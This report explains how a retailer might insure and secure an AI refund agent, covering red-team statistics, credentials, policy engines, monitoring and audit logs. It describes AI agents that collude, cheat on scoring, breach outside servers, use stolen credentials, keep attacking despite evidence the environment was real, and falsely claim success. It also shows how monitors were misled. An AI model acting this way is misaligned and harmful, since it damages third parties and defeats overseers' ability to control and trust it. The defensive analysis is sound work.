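If the true success rate were above about 1%, 300 attempts would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. A single success in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

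Counting repeated runs of the same attack as separate attempts can make the upper bound too low. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 different attacks run ten times each. If each attack either always works or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the tester has only 30 observations, which gives an upper bound of about 9.5%. The correct bound usually lies between that figure and the one for 300 independent attempts, so a report should give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of runs.

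The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested. Three hundred fixed attacks could all fail against a defence that an adaptive attacker beats most of the time. The same problem arises when the agent provider fixes every weakness the test found and then runs the same attacks again. The second result will look excellent because the provider has built the agent to pass that test. A fairer retest would use attacks the provider hasn't seen, on the exact version of the agent that the retailer will use.

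### From a success rate to a yearly loss

An insurer needs two more numbers, the rate of attempts and the damage per success:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × success rate × average damage per success

Two attacks on the refund agent might each succeed 1% of the time (all figures here are invented). Dishonest customers try 2,000 times a year to get an undeserved refund, and each success costs $300, so the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.01 × $300 = $6,000 a year. Thieves try only 20 times a year to extract customer records, but each success costs $150,000, so the expected loss is $30,000 a year. Reporting only the success rate would make the two attacks look equally serious.

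The number of attempts depends on how attractive the retailer is to thieves and how easily they can reach the agent, so it has to come from records of the agent at work, not from the test. The damage from each successful attack depends partly on the other controls. For example, a daily cap on refunds reduces the loss without changing the success rate.

Multiplying by an average rate also assumes that each attacker tries only once. At the competition's lowest rate, 0.5%, somebody who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then repeat the successful attack, at a success rate far above 0.5%, until somebody notices. It may also work elsewhere, because some attack strategies from the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several families of models. A tester can help by rerunning each successful attack many times and reporting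 how often it works.

With those additions, test results can become one of the inputs to a premium.

### When the test does the damage

A tester's own agents can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards and, supposedly, no internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the evidence, and OpenAI could redact non-public information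 from the report.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the one service that OpenAI had left open to them, a store of software packages, where they also left messages for one another. They then broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Impossible tasks made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

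In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking exercises built by one contractor. These incidents began with a simpler mistake, a misconfiguration that left internet access open when the models had been told they had none. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

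In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described these events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September, the company had concluded that the models were also reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The later view seems better supported, because Anthropic had by then rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In those reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the company made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

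#### Isolating the test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for contractors who test its models' hacking skills. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the contractor should verify this before every evaluation. The model should first try to escape under close supervision, so that people can find weaknesses in the environment. The contractor should also confirm that each task has a solution. Instructions should state limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts, which may turn out to be false. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond its limits.

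Monitoring would probably have helped OpenAI, which had monitors for models' written reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But Anthropic found that a monitor of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

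The refund agent is much less likely to attack a stranger's servers, because nobody is asking it to hack anything. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and harness used in its ordinary product. A test of the refund agent is more likely to pay real refunds or email real customers by accident. The tester can prevent this by giving the agent a simulated payment system, a mail server that delivers nothing, invented customer records and a copy of the courier's server. The automated attacker may be more dangerous than the agent it is testing, because it has been instructed to break in, and it needs stricter isolation.

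#### Liability to outsiders

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

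No court has ruled on these claims, and a state's action under consumer-protection and nuisance law is a poor guide to what Hugging Face could recover in its own suit. The foreseeability argument could still matter to smaller companies, because after the summer of 2026 a tester who lets a hacking agent reach the internet will find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

The victims may also be slow to complain. Anthropic didn't find its earliest incident, which it traced to January 2026, until August, and the first two organisations it reached about the other incidents hadn't noticed the intrusions. An insurer covering the refund agent should therefore check whether the policy covers harm done during testing and how long afterwards an outsider can bring a claim.

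The retailer, the agent provider and the tester should settle in their contract who checks the isolation, who can stop a run and who pays if the test harms an outsider. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection in its first three incidents to a misunderstanding with its contractor.

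## Identifying an agent and authorising its actions

Each time the live refund agent sends a request to the payment system, authentication establishes which agent it is. A delegation, by which a person grants the agent some of their own authority, establishes whom it is acting for. Authorisation is the decision about whether the agent may take this action now.

Many companies skip all three by giving the agent an employee's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, describes this as a common way to get agents working quickly. If the refund agent logs in as the refunds manager, the payment records will show that the manager paid every refund. After a theft, the retailer won't be able to tell from them whether the agent or the manager was responsible, and its insurer may not know whether to treat the loss as an agent's failure or an employee's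 crime.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer wants $60 back for a broken kettle. In a well-designed system, the refund might go like this (the details are invented).

1. The harness holds a private key that belongs to this agent alone. It uses the key to identify the agent to the retailer's token service, which issues temporary permissions called tokens.
2. The token service finds the delegation that the refunds manager signed on 1 December. The agent may refund up to $500 per order, only to the card that paid, until 31 December.
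3. The service narrows that authority to the job at hand. The customer has logged in and owns order 1182, so the service issues a token for refunds of up to $60 on order 1182, valid for ten minutes.
4. The model requests a $60 refund. Before running the tool call, the harness sends it to a policy engine, which is ordinary software that compares requests with written rules. The engine checks the token, order, amount and card, and then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person.
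5. The payment service, which alone holds the key to the retailer's account, checks the token again, pays the $60 and returns a receipt. The harness adds the decision and the receipt to the execution trace.

The token combines the manager's authority over the money with the customer's right to see one order. If it carried only the manager's authority, a customer could persuade the agent to look up somebody else's order.

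### Signatures, expiry and replay

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. If someone raises the limit in the manager's delegation from $500 to $5,000, the check fails. An engineer who wants the higher limit must get the manager to sign a new delegation, which leaves a dated record of the change for the insurer.

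Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST warns that developers often leave tokens and long-lived access keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Expiry limits the damage if one is stolen. Suppose a stolen token lets a thief issue one $500 refund a minute on any order. If the token expires after ten minutes, the thief can take at most $5,000. With a permanent key that grants the same access, a theft at midnight that is discovered at eight in the morning could lose $240,000.

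The retailer can also revoke a token, or cancel it before it expires, but this works only if the payment service checks with the issuer that the token is still valid. A service that checks only the signature will accept a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) requires the sender to sign each request with a private key tied to the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

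Someone who can't forge a request may be able to copy a valid one and send it again, which is called a replay. To prevent this, the harness gives each refund request a unique number, and the payment service rejects any request whose number it has already received. The number also prevents a double payment when a connection drops and the harness resends the request. It doesn't help if the model requests a refund it has already made, because the harness treats this as a new request and gives it a new number. The retailer therefore needs a separate rule that total refunds on an order can't exceed the order's price.

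### A policy check before every tool call

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) sets out a design for the policy engine. Each agent has a "passport", a signed list of what it may do and within what limits. The harness holds every tool call until the engine has decided whether to allow it. The engine denies the call if the passport is inactive, doesn't list that kind of action or has too low a level of identity verification, or if no policy covers the action. Otherwise, it applies the policy's own rules. In the paper's refund example, it denies the call if the amount exceeds the limit, the currency is unsupported or the reason code is not on an approved list.

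The rules only compare numbers and look up items in lists, so the same request always gets the same answer, no matter what text persuaded the model to make it. If the engine is unavailable, the harness denies the call. The engine also signs a record of each decision.

The refund policy as printed would be too weak for the retailer, because the model supplies the reason code and planted text could make it write "damaged". The policy also has no rule about where the money goes. The engine in the kettle example is stricter because it compares the request with the order and the card in the retailer's own records.

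Uchibeke tested the design in a public game where players tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. The hardest level had a $5,000 prize.

| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any recipient, high limits | No permitted actions, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

At the easiest level, the model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of attempts, and the engine blocked only five of the requests it received. The model alone was therefore a poor safeguard.

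The zero at the hardest level is less impressive than it looks, because an agent with no permitted actions and a $0 limit can't make legitimate payments either. Elsewhere, the paper says this policy allows transfers to listed recipients within limits, which is hard to reconcile with a $0 limit. Nobody got past the engine by persuading the model, but the game didn't measure false denials, and players mostly tried persuasion rather than attacks on the software. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the system. Progent, a similar system that withstood Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks, provides better support for the general approach.

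The check is fast enough for refunds. The median decision took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, not counting the time to reach the server.

A more serious limitation is that version 1.0 checks each call separately, so it would allow a hundred refunds of $499 if it allowed one. The paper's sample passport includes a daily cap, but only the draft of version 1.1 has the running totals needed to enforce one. Until version 1.1 is released, the retailer's payment service would have to keep the total. Version 1.0 also has no rules for an agent that passes work to another agent.

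Large suppliers are building similar controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines software controls on agents with optional hardware monitoring.

### Keeping the payment key away from the model

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, calls for "a hard separation between cognition and custody". The model decides what to request, and a separate service holds the key that moves the money.

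Their argument depends on the difference between planted text that makes the agent request a payment it shouldn't and planted text that makes it reveal the key or sign with it directly. For the refund agent, the $500 ceiling and any daily cap would still apply to a bad request. A thief who had the key could send payments from another computer, where none of the retailer's checks would run. Some agents are already exposed to the second kind of attack, since OpenClaw can give a model direct control of private keys.

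A separate payment service can also catch tampering that occurs after the model has made its decision. If the model correctly requests a refund to the customer's card but a compromised plug-in substitutes another account, the service can detect the mismatch by comparing the final payment with the original request.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that extra signatures and special hardware for keys may be too slow for high-frequency trading, but a customer waiting for $60 won't notice the delay. They offer little evidence on how often agents lose keys and list only one work that directly demonstrates such an attack. The case for separation is still strong because it places little burden on the retailer, and nothing built into a key limits the loss if it is stolen.

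### Payment and identity protocols

The refund agent can use the retailer's existing card processor. New payment protocols matter more when an agent buys from a stranger, as a customer's shopping agent might. Mao and colleagues compared several of these protocols as they stood in early 2026.

| Protocol | How it works | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | A server replies to a request with payment instructions, and the agent pays and asks again | Early adopters, including Coinbase |
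| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Works similarly, but adds receipts and can tie a payment to one exact request | Live, and the most mature of the group |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The agent declares a payment before making it, so that a verifier can compare the two | No widely adopted implementation |
| OKX Agent Payments Protocol | Adds negotiation, and plans to hold money until delivery and handle disputes | Newly announced |

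MPP, which Stripe and Tempo developed, can include a hash of the request in the payment challenge, so someone who intercepts a valid payment credential can't attach it to a different request. None of these protocols can detect whether planted text prompted the payment. Other protocols deal with trust between agents. ERC-8004, for example, is a draft Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reputations.

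Identity standards are older, and companies can use several of them for agents already. NIST names these among others.

| Standard | What it would do for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Give the running agent its own identity |
| OAuth 2.0 | Let the manager grant limited access without sharing a password |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Let a token state exact terms, such as "order 1182, up to $60" |
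| Transaction Tokens (in development) | Carry the original limits along when one agent passes work to another |
| AuthZEN | Give the harness a standard way to consult a policy engine |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, is less confident in the older standards. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* notes that OAuth and similar systems assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and may act for several people. The OpenID Foundation (2026) likewise told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than existing identity systems deliver. This is a smaller problem for the refund agent than for a general-purpose assistant, because the retailer can list nearly everything the refund agent should do.

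NIST's own work on agents is unfinished. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting tokens, including how to issue, verify and revoke them. In October, Booth (2026) published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project was still inviting comments in November.

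*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, reached version 1.0 in March, but NIST has no standard for agent identity yet. An insurer would learn less by asking whether an agent meets a NIST standard than by asking how long the agent's tokens last, who can change its limits and how quickly the retailer can revoke its access.

### What a valid credential cannot prove

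Suppose a thief inserts text into a delivery note, instructing the refund agent to refund an order that arrived intact. The agent's credential is genuine, the manager's delegation is current and the amount is within the limit. The request will pass authentication, which establishes which agent sent it but not why. The policy engine will catch it only if a rule compares the claim with something the thief doesn't control, such as a photograph or the customer's history of returns. Uchibeke cites a real case in which an attacker used a valid credential to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP server.

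Signing the text that an agent reads would help a little. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes signing an agent's inputs so that software can check where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. This would expose a delivery note that someone changed after the courier sent it, but not a note that was already malicious when the courier's system signed it, or a lie from a customer who had logged in properly.

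A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief's signatures are mathematically as valid as the owner's. A thief who has the agent's key can act within the agent's limits, and one who has the refunds manager's key can sign a new delegation and set those limits. Uchibeke's design assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys. The retailer can store keys in hardware that signs messages without releasing the keys, but an intruder who controls the harness can still use the hardware to sign messages.

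An intruder in the harness could also skip the policy check. Attestation, which is evidence that a machine is running the expected, unaltered software, can reveal such tampering. But the expected software can still run a model that follows planted instructions, so attestation doesn't solve the problem of the delivery note.

The retailer also has little control over identity on the customer's side. If a customer gives a shopping agent their password, the retailer may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, and will record the agent's requests as the customer's. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easier.

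### Human approval and fixed limits

A person can notice things that a simple rule misses, such as a third report of a broken kettle this month from the same address. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that people may click through the requests without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". NIST also warns of consent fatigue, and compares it to attacks in which thieves send login prompts until the victim approves one. Neither gives figures for how quickly reviewers of agents stop paying attention.

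The invented figures for the refund agent show why they might. One person approving all 100,000 actions a year would face about 400 every working day. At an error rate of one in a thousand, two of the 2,000 requests in a week would be wrong. If the retailer required approval only for refunds above $200, and there were 5,000 of those a year, the reviewer would have 20 a day and time to look into each. At the same error rate, though, the reviewer would see a mistake only about once every ten weeks.

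A fixed limit, unlike a human reviewer, isn't subject to fatigue. Suppose the retailer normally refunds $8,000 a day and caps the daily total at $20,000. In the bad weekend described earlier, the cap would cut the unwarranted refunds from $800,000 to at most $40,000. After the $10,000 deductible, the insurer would owe at most $30,000 instead of $500,000. However, the cap would also block legitimate refunds during the rush of returns after Christmas, and until the limit is reached, it would allow an undeserved $60 refund as readily as a deserved one.

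The retailer should therefore apply fixed limits to every action and reserve human review for large refunds and for days when the agent reaches its cap. The reviewer should see the order, the photograph and the customer's past refunds directly from the retailer's systems, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction will probably write a convincing summary. Uchibeke's design includes a way to refer a call to a person, but the software doesn't implement it yet, so the game provides no evidence of how well approval works.

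For longer jobs, a person can approve a whole plan in advance, which NIST mentions as one way to reduce the number of approval prompts. A second AI agent could also review refunds cheaply, but Mao and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model may all be vulnerable to the same attack.

Attackers can use requests for human input to steal information. The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. A courier's compromised server could use this feature to ask the refund agent's customers for their passwords. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but the retailer would be safer if its harness blocked such requests.

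## Monitoring a running agent and keeping reliable records

A refund can pass every check on identity and authority and still be a mistake. Monitoring means examining an agent's actions while it works, or soon afterwards, so that software or a person can step in before the loss grows. It relies on the execution trace, which people will also need if they later disagree about what the agent did.

### What a monitor watches

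The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things monitoring can detect. The invented entries below show what the signs might look like for the refund agent.

| What the monitor watches | A sign of trouble | Suitable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent requests a refund without looking up the order | Fixed rule |
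| Spending | Refunds reach $6,000 by ten in the morning | Fixed rule |
| Data flows | An email contains text from another customer's order | Fixed rule |
| Departures from past behaviour | The agent accepts 95% of damage claims after months at 70% | Statistical detector |
| Content of messages | An email promises something the returns policy doesn't | Another language model |

A fixed rule misses whatever its author didn't anticipate. A statistical detector learns from past records what is normal and scores each action by how unusual it is. It may flag the rush of returns after Christmas as an attack, or learn to treat a slow theft as normal. A second language model can read the whole conversation and judge whether a refund fits the returns policy, but it is slower and costs more, and text that fools the agent may fool it too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)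 reports that frontier models are losing several of the properties that make monitoring possible.

### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

Suppose one household reports eight broken items in a month, each worth $60 and shown in a plausible photograph. Every refund is far below $500 and goes to the card used for the purchase, so a policy engine that checks one call at a time will allow all eight.

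Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe the same problem in two more serious settings, neither of which requires an attacker. An agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network can repeatedly lower the priority of the emergency services' share. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss the deadline for restoring that share. A hospital agent can speed up several discharges, each justified, and still break a rule on total observation time.

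To catch such sequences, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier steps. For the eight refunds, it could count damage claims by delivery address and raise an alarm at the third within 90 days. Zhang and colleagues propose also recording weaker signals for use in later checks. An odd phrase in a delivery note may not justify blocking anything, but it could lead the monitor to treat the next refund more cautiously.

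Lotfi and colleagues set out a research agenda and report no experiments. They point out that existing tools either check actions one at a time, learn from past behaviour, or enforce handwritten rules about sequences of actions. Handwritten rules are enough for the refund agent because its job is narrow. But if the returns policy doesn't limit repeated claims, the retailer must set a limit before the monitor can enforce it.

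### How many alarms are false

Suppose the monitor examines all 100,000 of the refund agent's yearly actions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (these figures are invented):

true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are for harmful actions. Most are false even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, because there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one.

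If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing the year's alarms takes about 182 hours, or 44 minutes every working day. The retailer can change this workload by moving the threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm.

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Review time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 100 | 41% | 28 hours |
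| Medium | 90 | 999 | 8% | 182 hours |
| Low | 97 | 4,995 | 2% | 849 hours |

At $200 per mistake, moving from the high threshold to the medium one prevents another $4,000 of losses for 153 more hours of review, or about $26 an hour. Going from medium to low prevents only $1,400 more for another 667 hours, or about $2 an hour. The medium threshold therefore makes sense if review costs less than about $26 an hour, and the low one only where a single mistake could be very expensive, such as in emails that contain personal data.

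The retailer could also start from the staff it has. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends setting a false-alarm budget α and choosing the threshold t that catches the most harm within it:

maximise R₁(t), subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

Here R₁ is the share of harmful actions caught and R₀ is the share of harmless ones flagged. If the retailer has time to review 1,000 false alarms a year, α is about 1%. Scores that average a monitor's performance over every possible threshold are less useful, because the retailer will use only one threshold.

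An alarm threshold that works for flagging actions for review may be far too low for stopping the agent. In tests of a detector for agents that leak information, *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found that a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per tool call produced at least one alarm in 59% of episodes. At that rate, halting the agent at every alarm would interrupt most of its jobs.

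More review can also make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72%, the figure fell to 22%. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious request among dozens of harmless ones. Turan assumed the rate of decline rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation doesn't show how many alarms the retailer's reviewer can handle.

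### What tests of monitors have found

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on 108 coding-agent runs that went wrong and 108 matching runs that didn't. Language models generated the runs from patterns in real incidents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tries to predict from the early part of a run whether the agent will fail.

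Auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent Claude Code, is in everyday use. It is meant to block overeager actions like those in Anthropic's incident log, where its agents deleted branches of code through a misunderstanding, uploaded an engineer's access token and tried to alter a live database. gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's own figures, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test.

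| Monitor | Test | Bad cases caught | Good cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | Coding runs (Felicia and colleagues) | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Language model | The same runs | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Patterns, with the model for unclear cases | The same runs | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| Aegis | 48 chosen attacks, 500 harmless calls (Nian and colleagues) | 100% | 1.2% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions, 10,000 real calls (gu-log) | 83% | 0.4% |
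| Auto mode | 253 actions in varied scenarios (besthub.dev) | 19% | 19.8% |
| PrefixGuard | Simulated customer service (*PrefixGuard*) | 84% | 9% |

The text patterns did badly because the same command can be routine in one coding task and destructive in another. Their poor performance is weak evidence against the refund agent's fixed rules, which compare amounts and count claims.

Auto mode's two results differ widely. With only 52 examples, Anthropic's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, still far below the stress test's 81%. The stress test varied how vague the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do, and a language model labelled most of the actions, so its figure may not reflect ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the monitor matched or beat manual review on every measure, including in a study with 1,053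 paid testers. However, the comparison was with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a low standard.

The first stage of auto mode shows the same trade-off as the retailer's threshold. By itself, it missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. The full monitor cut false alarms to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. At those rates, it would catch 83 of the refund agent's 100 harmful actions and raise about 400 false alarms.

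The share of alarms that are correct depends just as much on how often harm occurs. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of their language model's alarms would be correct if 8.1% of runs went wrong. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct for the refund agent, where one action in a thousand is harmful.

An alarm must also come in time. For the bad runs each monitor caught, Felicia and colleagues measured how often the alarm came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. The rate was 89% for the language model and 23% for the text patterns, about the same as choosing a step at random. On average, the text patterns raised the alarm five steps too early, on harmless code. Even a three-step delay is too long for a refund, because a single tool call pays the money. The monitor has to check that call before the harness runs it.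 Aegis took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to do this check.

A monitor that raises no alarms may be failing to detect problems. PrefixGuard did well on customer service, but it caught at most 25% and 31% of failures on two other benchmarks. It raised no alarms in 25 of the 48 configurations and repeats tested. The retailer should therefore test its monitor with known bad refunds from time to time. AISI did something similar with a monitor for models that cheat in tests. It used examples that people had found by hand to estimate the monitor's miss rate, and treated the monitor's count as a minimum.

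OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is harder to judge. According to IT Brief Australia, it examined tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by deliberate tests. It flagged every case that employees reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both it and the employees missed.

Sometimes the retailer can check an outcome directly instead of relying on a detector, which can miss failures and raise false alarms. For example, payment records show whether the refund agent paid a refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent claimed success but had failed. When people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs on a customer-service benchmark, a simple statistical detector found 72% of these failures, while the best language-model judge found 13%. Half of the statistical detector's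 alarms were false.

### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response is to hold one tool call until a person reviews it. If the doubts concern one customer, the harness can pause that conversation and leave the agent working for everyone else. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

Widespread problems call for stopping the whole agent. In the bad weekend described earlier, a faulty update made the agent pay 2,000 unwarranted refunds of $400 each. A monitor that caught 90% of them would raise about 38 alarms an hour, against around three on an ordinary day. If the harness paused the agent at the tenth alarm within an hour, it would stop after about 16 minutes and 11 bad refunds, at a cost of $4,400. The daily cap alone would allow $40,000. However, if the update had changed the copy of the returns policy that the agent and the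 monitor share, the monitor might approve every refund.

An automatic pause also lets a malicious customer shut down the service by sending ten suspicious messages. The retailer can make this harder by counting only alarms from unrelated accounts.

If someone may have stolen the agent's key, the retailer must revoke the agent's credentials as well as pause it. Staff should copy the execution trace before they roll anything back, or they may erase the evidence. They can then undo some actions, for example by restoring altered orders from a backup or cancelling some payments before they settle. They can't recall an email, so the emails most likely to cause harm need a check before they go out. The retailer also needs to decide in advance who will answer an alarm on a Saturday night and whether that person has the authority to stop the agent.

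Restarting also requires a decision. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened their internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

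### What a record must contain

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor must be able to answer five questions about an agent's action. To answer them for the $60 kettle refund, the auditor would need records like these.

| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The order, amount and card in the request, and the payment service's reply |
| In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries and any human approval |
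| Did it follow the policy? | The policy in force and every fact that the policy depends on |
| Who was responsible? | The chain from the customer and the refunds manager through the agent to the payment service |
| Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Ordinary logs often lack the context needed to interpret an agent's actions. Suppose an agent requests a refund with the reason "changed mind", the policy engine denies it, and the agent tries again with "damaged". If the log shows only the successful request, this evasion of the rules looks like a normal refund.

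One missing fact can make a rule impossible to check. If the retailer allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and the trace omits delivery dates, an auditor can't tell whether any refund complied. Nian and colleagues call this result undecidable, rather than compliance or a violation. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, also propose recording the versions of the model, tools and controls in use, so that an auditor can compare them with the versions the provider approved.

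### Making changes visible

A hash chain links each record to the one before it, so that nobody can change an old record without disturbing every later one. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes the hash of record number i from the previous hash, the number and the record's contents rᵢ:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. For the refund agent, the process could run as follows.

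1. The harness writes the record of a tool call in a fixed format and computes its hash.
2. It signs the hash with a private key.
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash and a copy of the new records to outside storage, where it can add files but can't change or delete them.
4. An auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning and compares the result with the outside copies.

If someone changes a $600 refund to $60 in record 5,000, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute record 5,001. They could recalculate all the later hashes in seconds, but they couldn't sign them without the private key. An intruder who controls the harness could sign them, so the retailer needs the outside copies. With hourly copies, the intruder can rewrite only about the last hour of records without being caught, which is around 11 actions at the agent's average rate.

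The retailer may have to delete customers' personal data without breaking the chain. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers hashes of the contents, and the system stores the encrypted contents separately. The system can later erase the contents and still show that an action took place and what its outcome was.

### Finding what the harness left out

A hash chain protects records from later changes, but it doesn't show that they were true or complete when they were written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a harness falsify its records in 28 runs. The harness omitted the model's reply in half of the runs and added a sentence the model never produced in the other half. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

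Harnesses also leave things out of their records by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply that requests several tools at once and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that records from 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record.

Even careful readers miss many altered records. When researchers altered 115 records, one language model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. A panel of people noticed 37% of the alterations. Keeping a separate log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model worked much better. In one set of tests, comparing the records with this log revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

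The retailer already has outside records of the actions that matter most. Its card processor lists every refund, and its mail server logs every email. By comparing the processor's statement with the trace, the retailer can find refunds that the harness failed to record and refunds that were recorded but never paid. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a mail server shows four emails but the agent's signed log shows only three. Nobody can tell who sent the fourth because the agent shares its account with people, which is another reason to give the agent its own identity.

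Record-keeping rules don't yet require this kind of comparison. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute. A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft internet standard, has each participant write its own records and makes independent logging optional.

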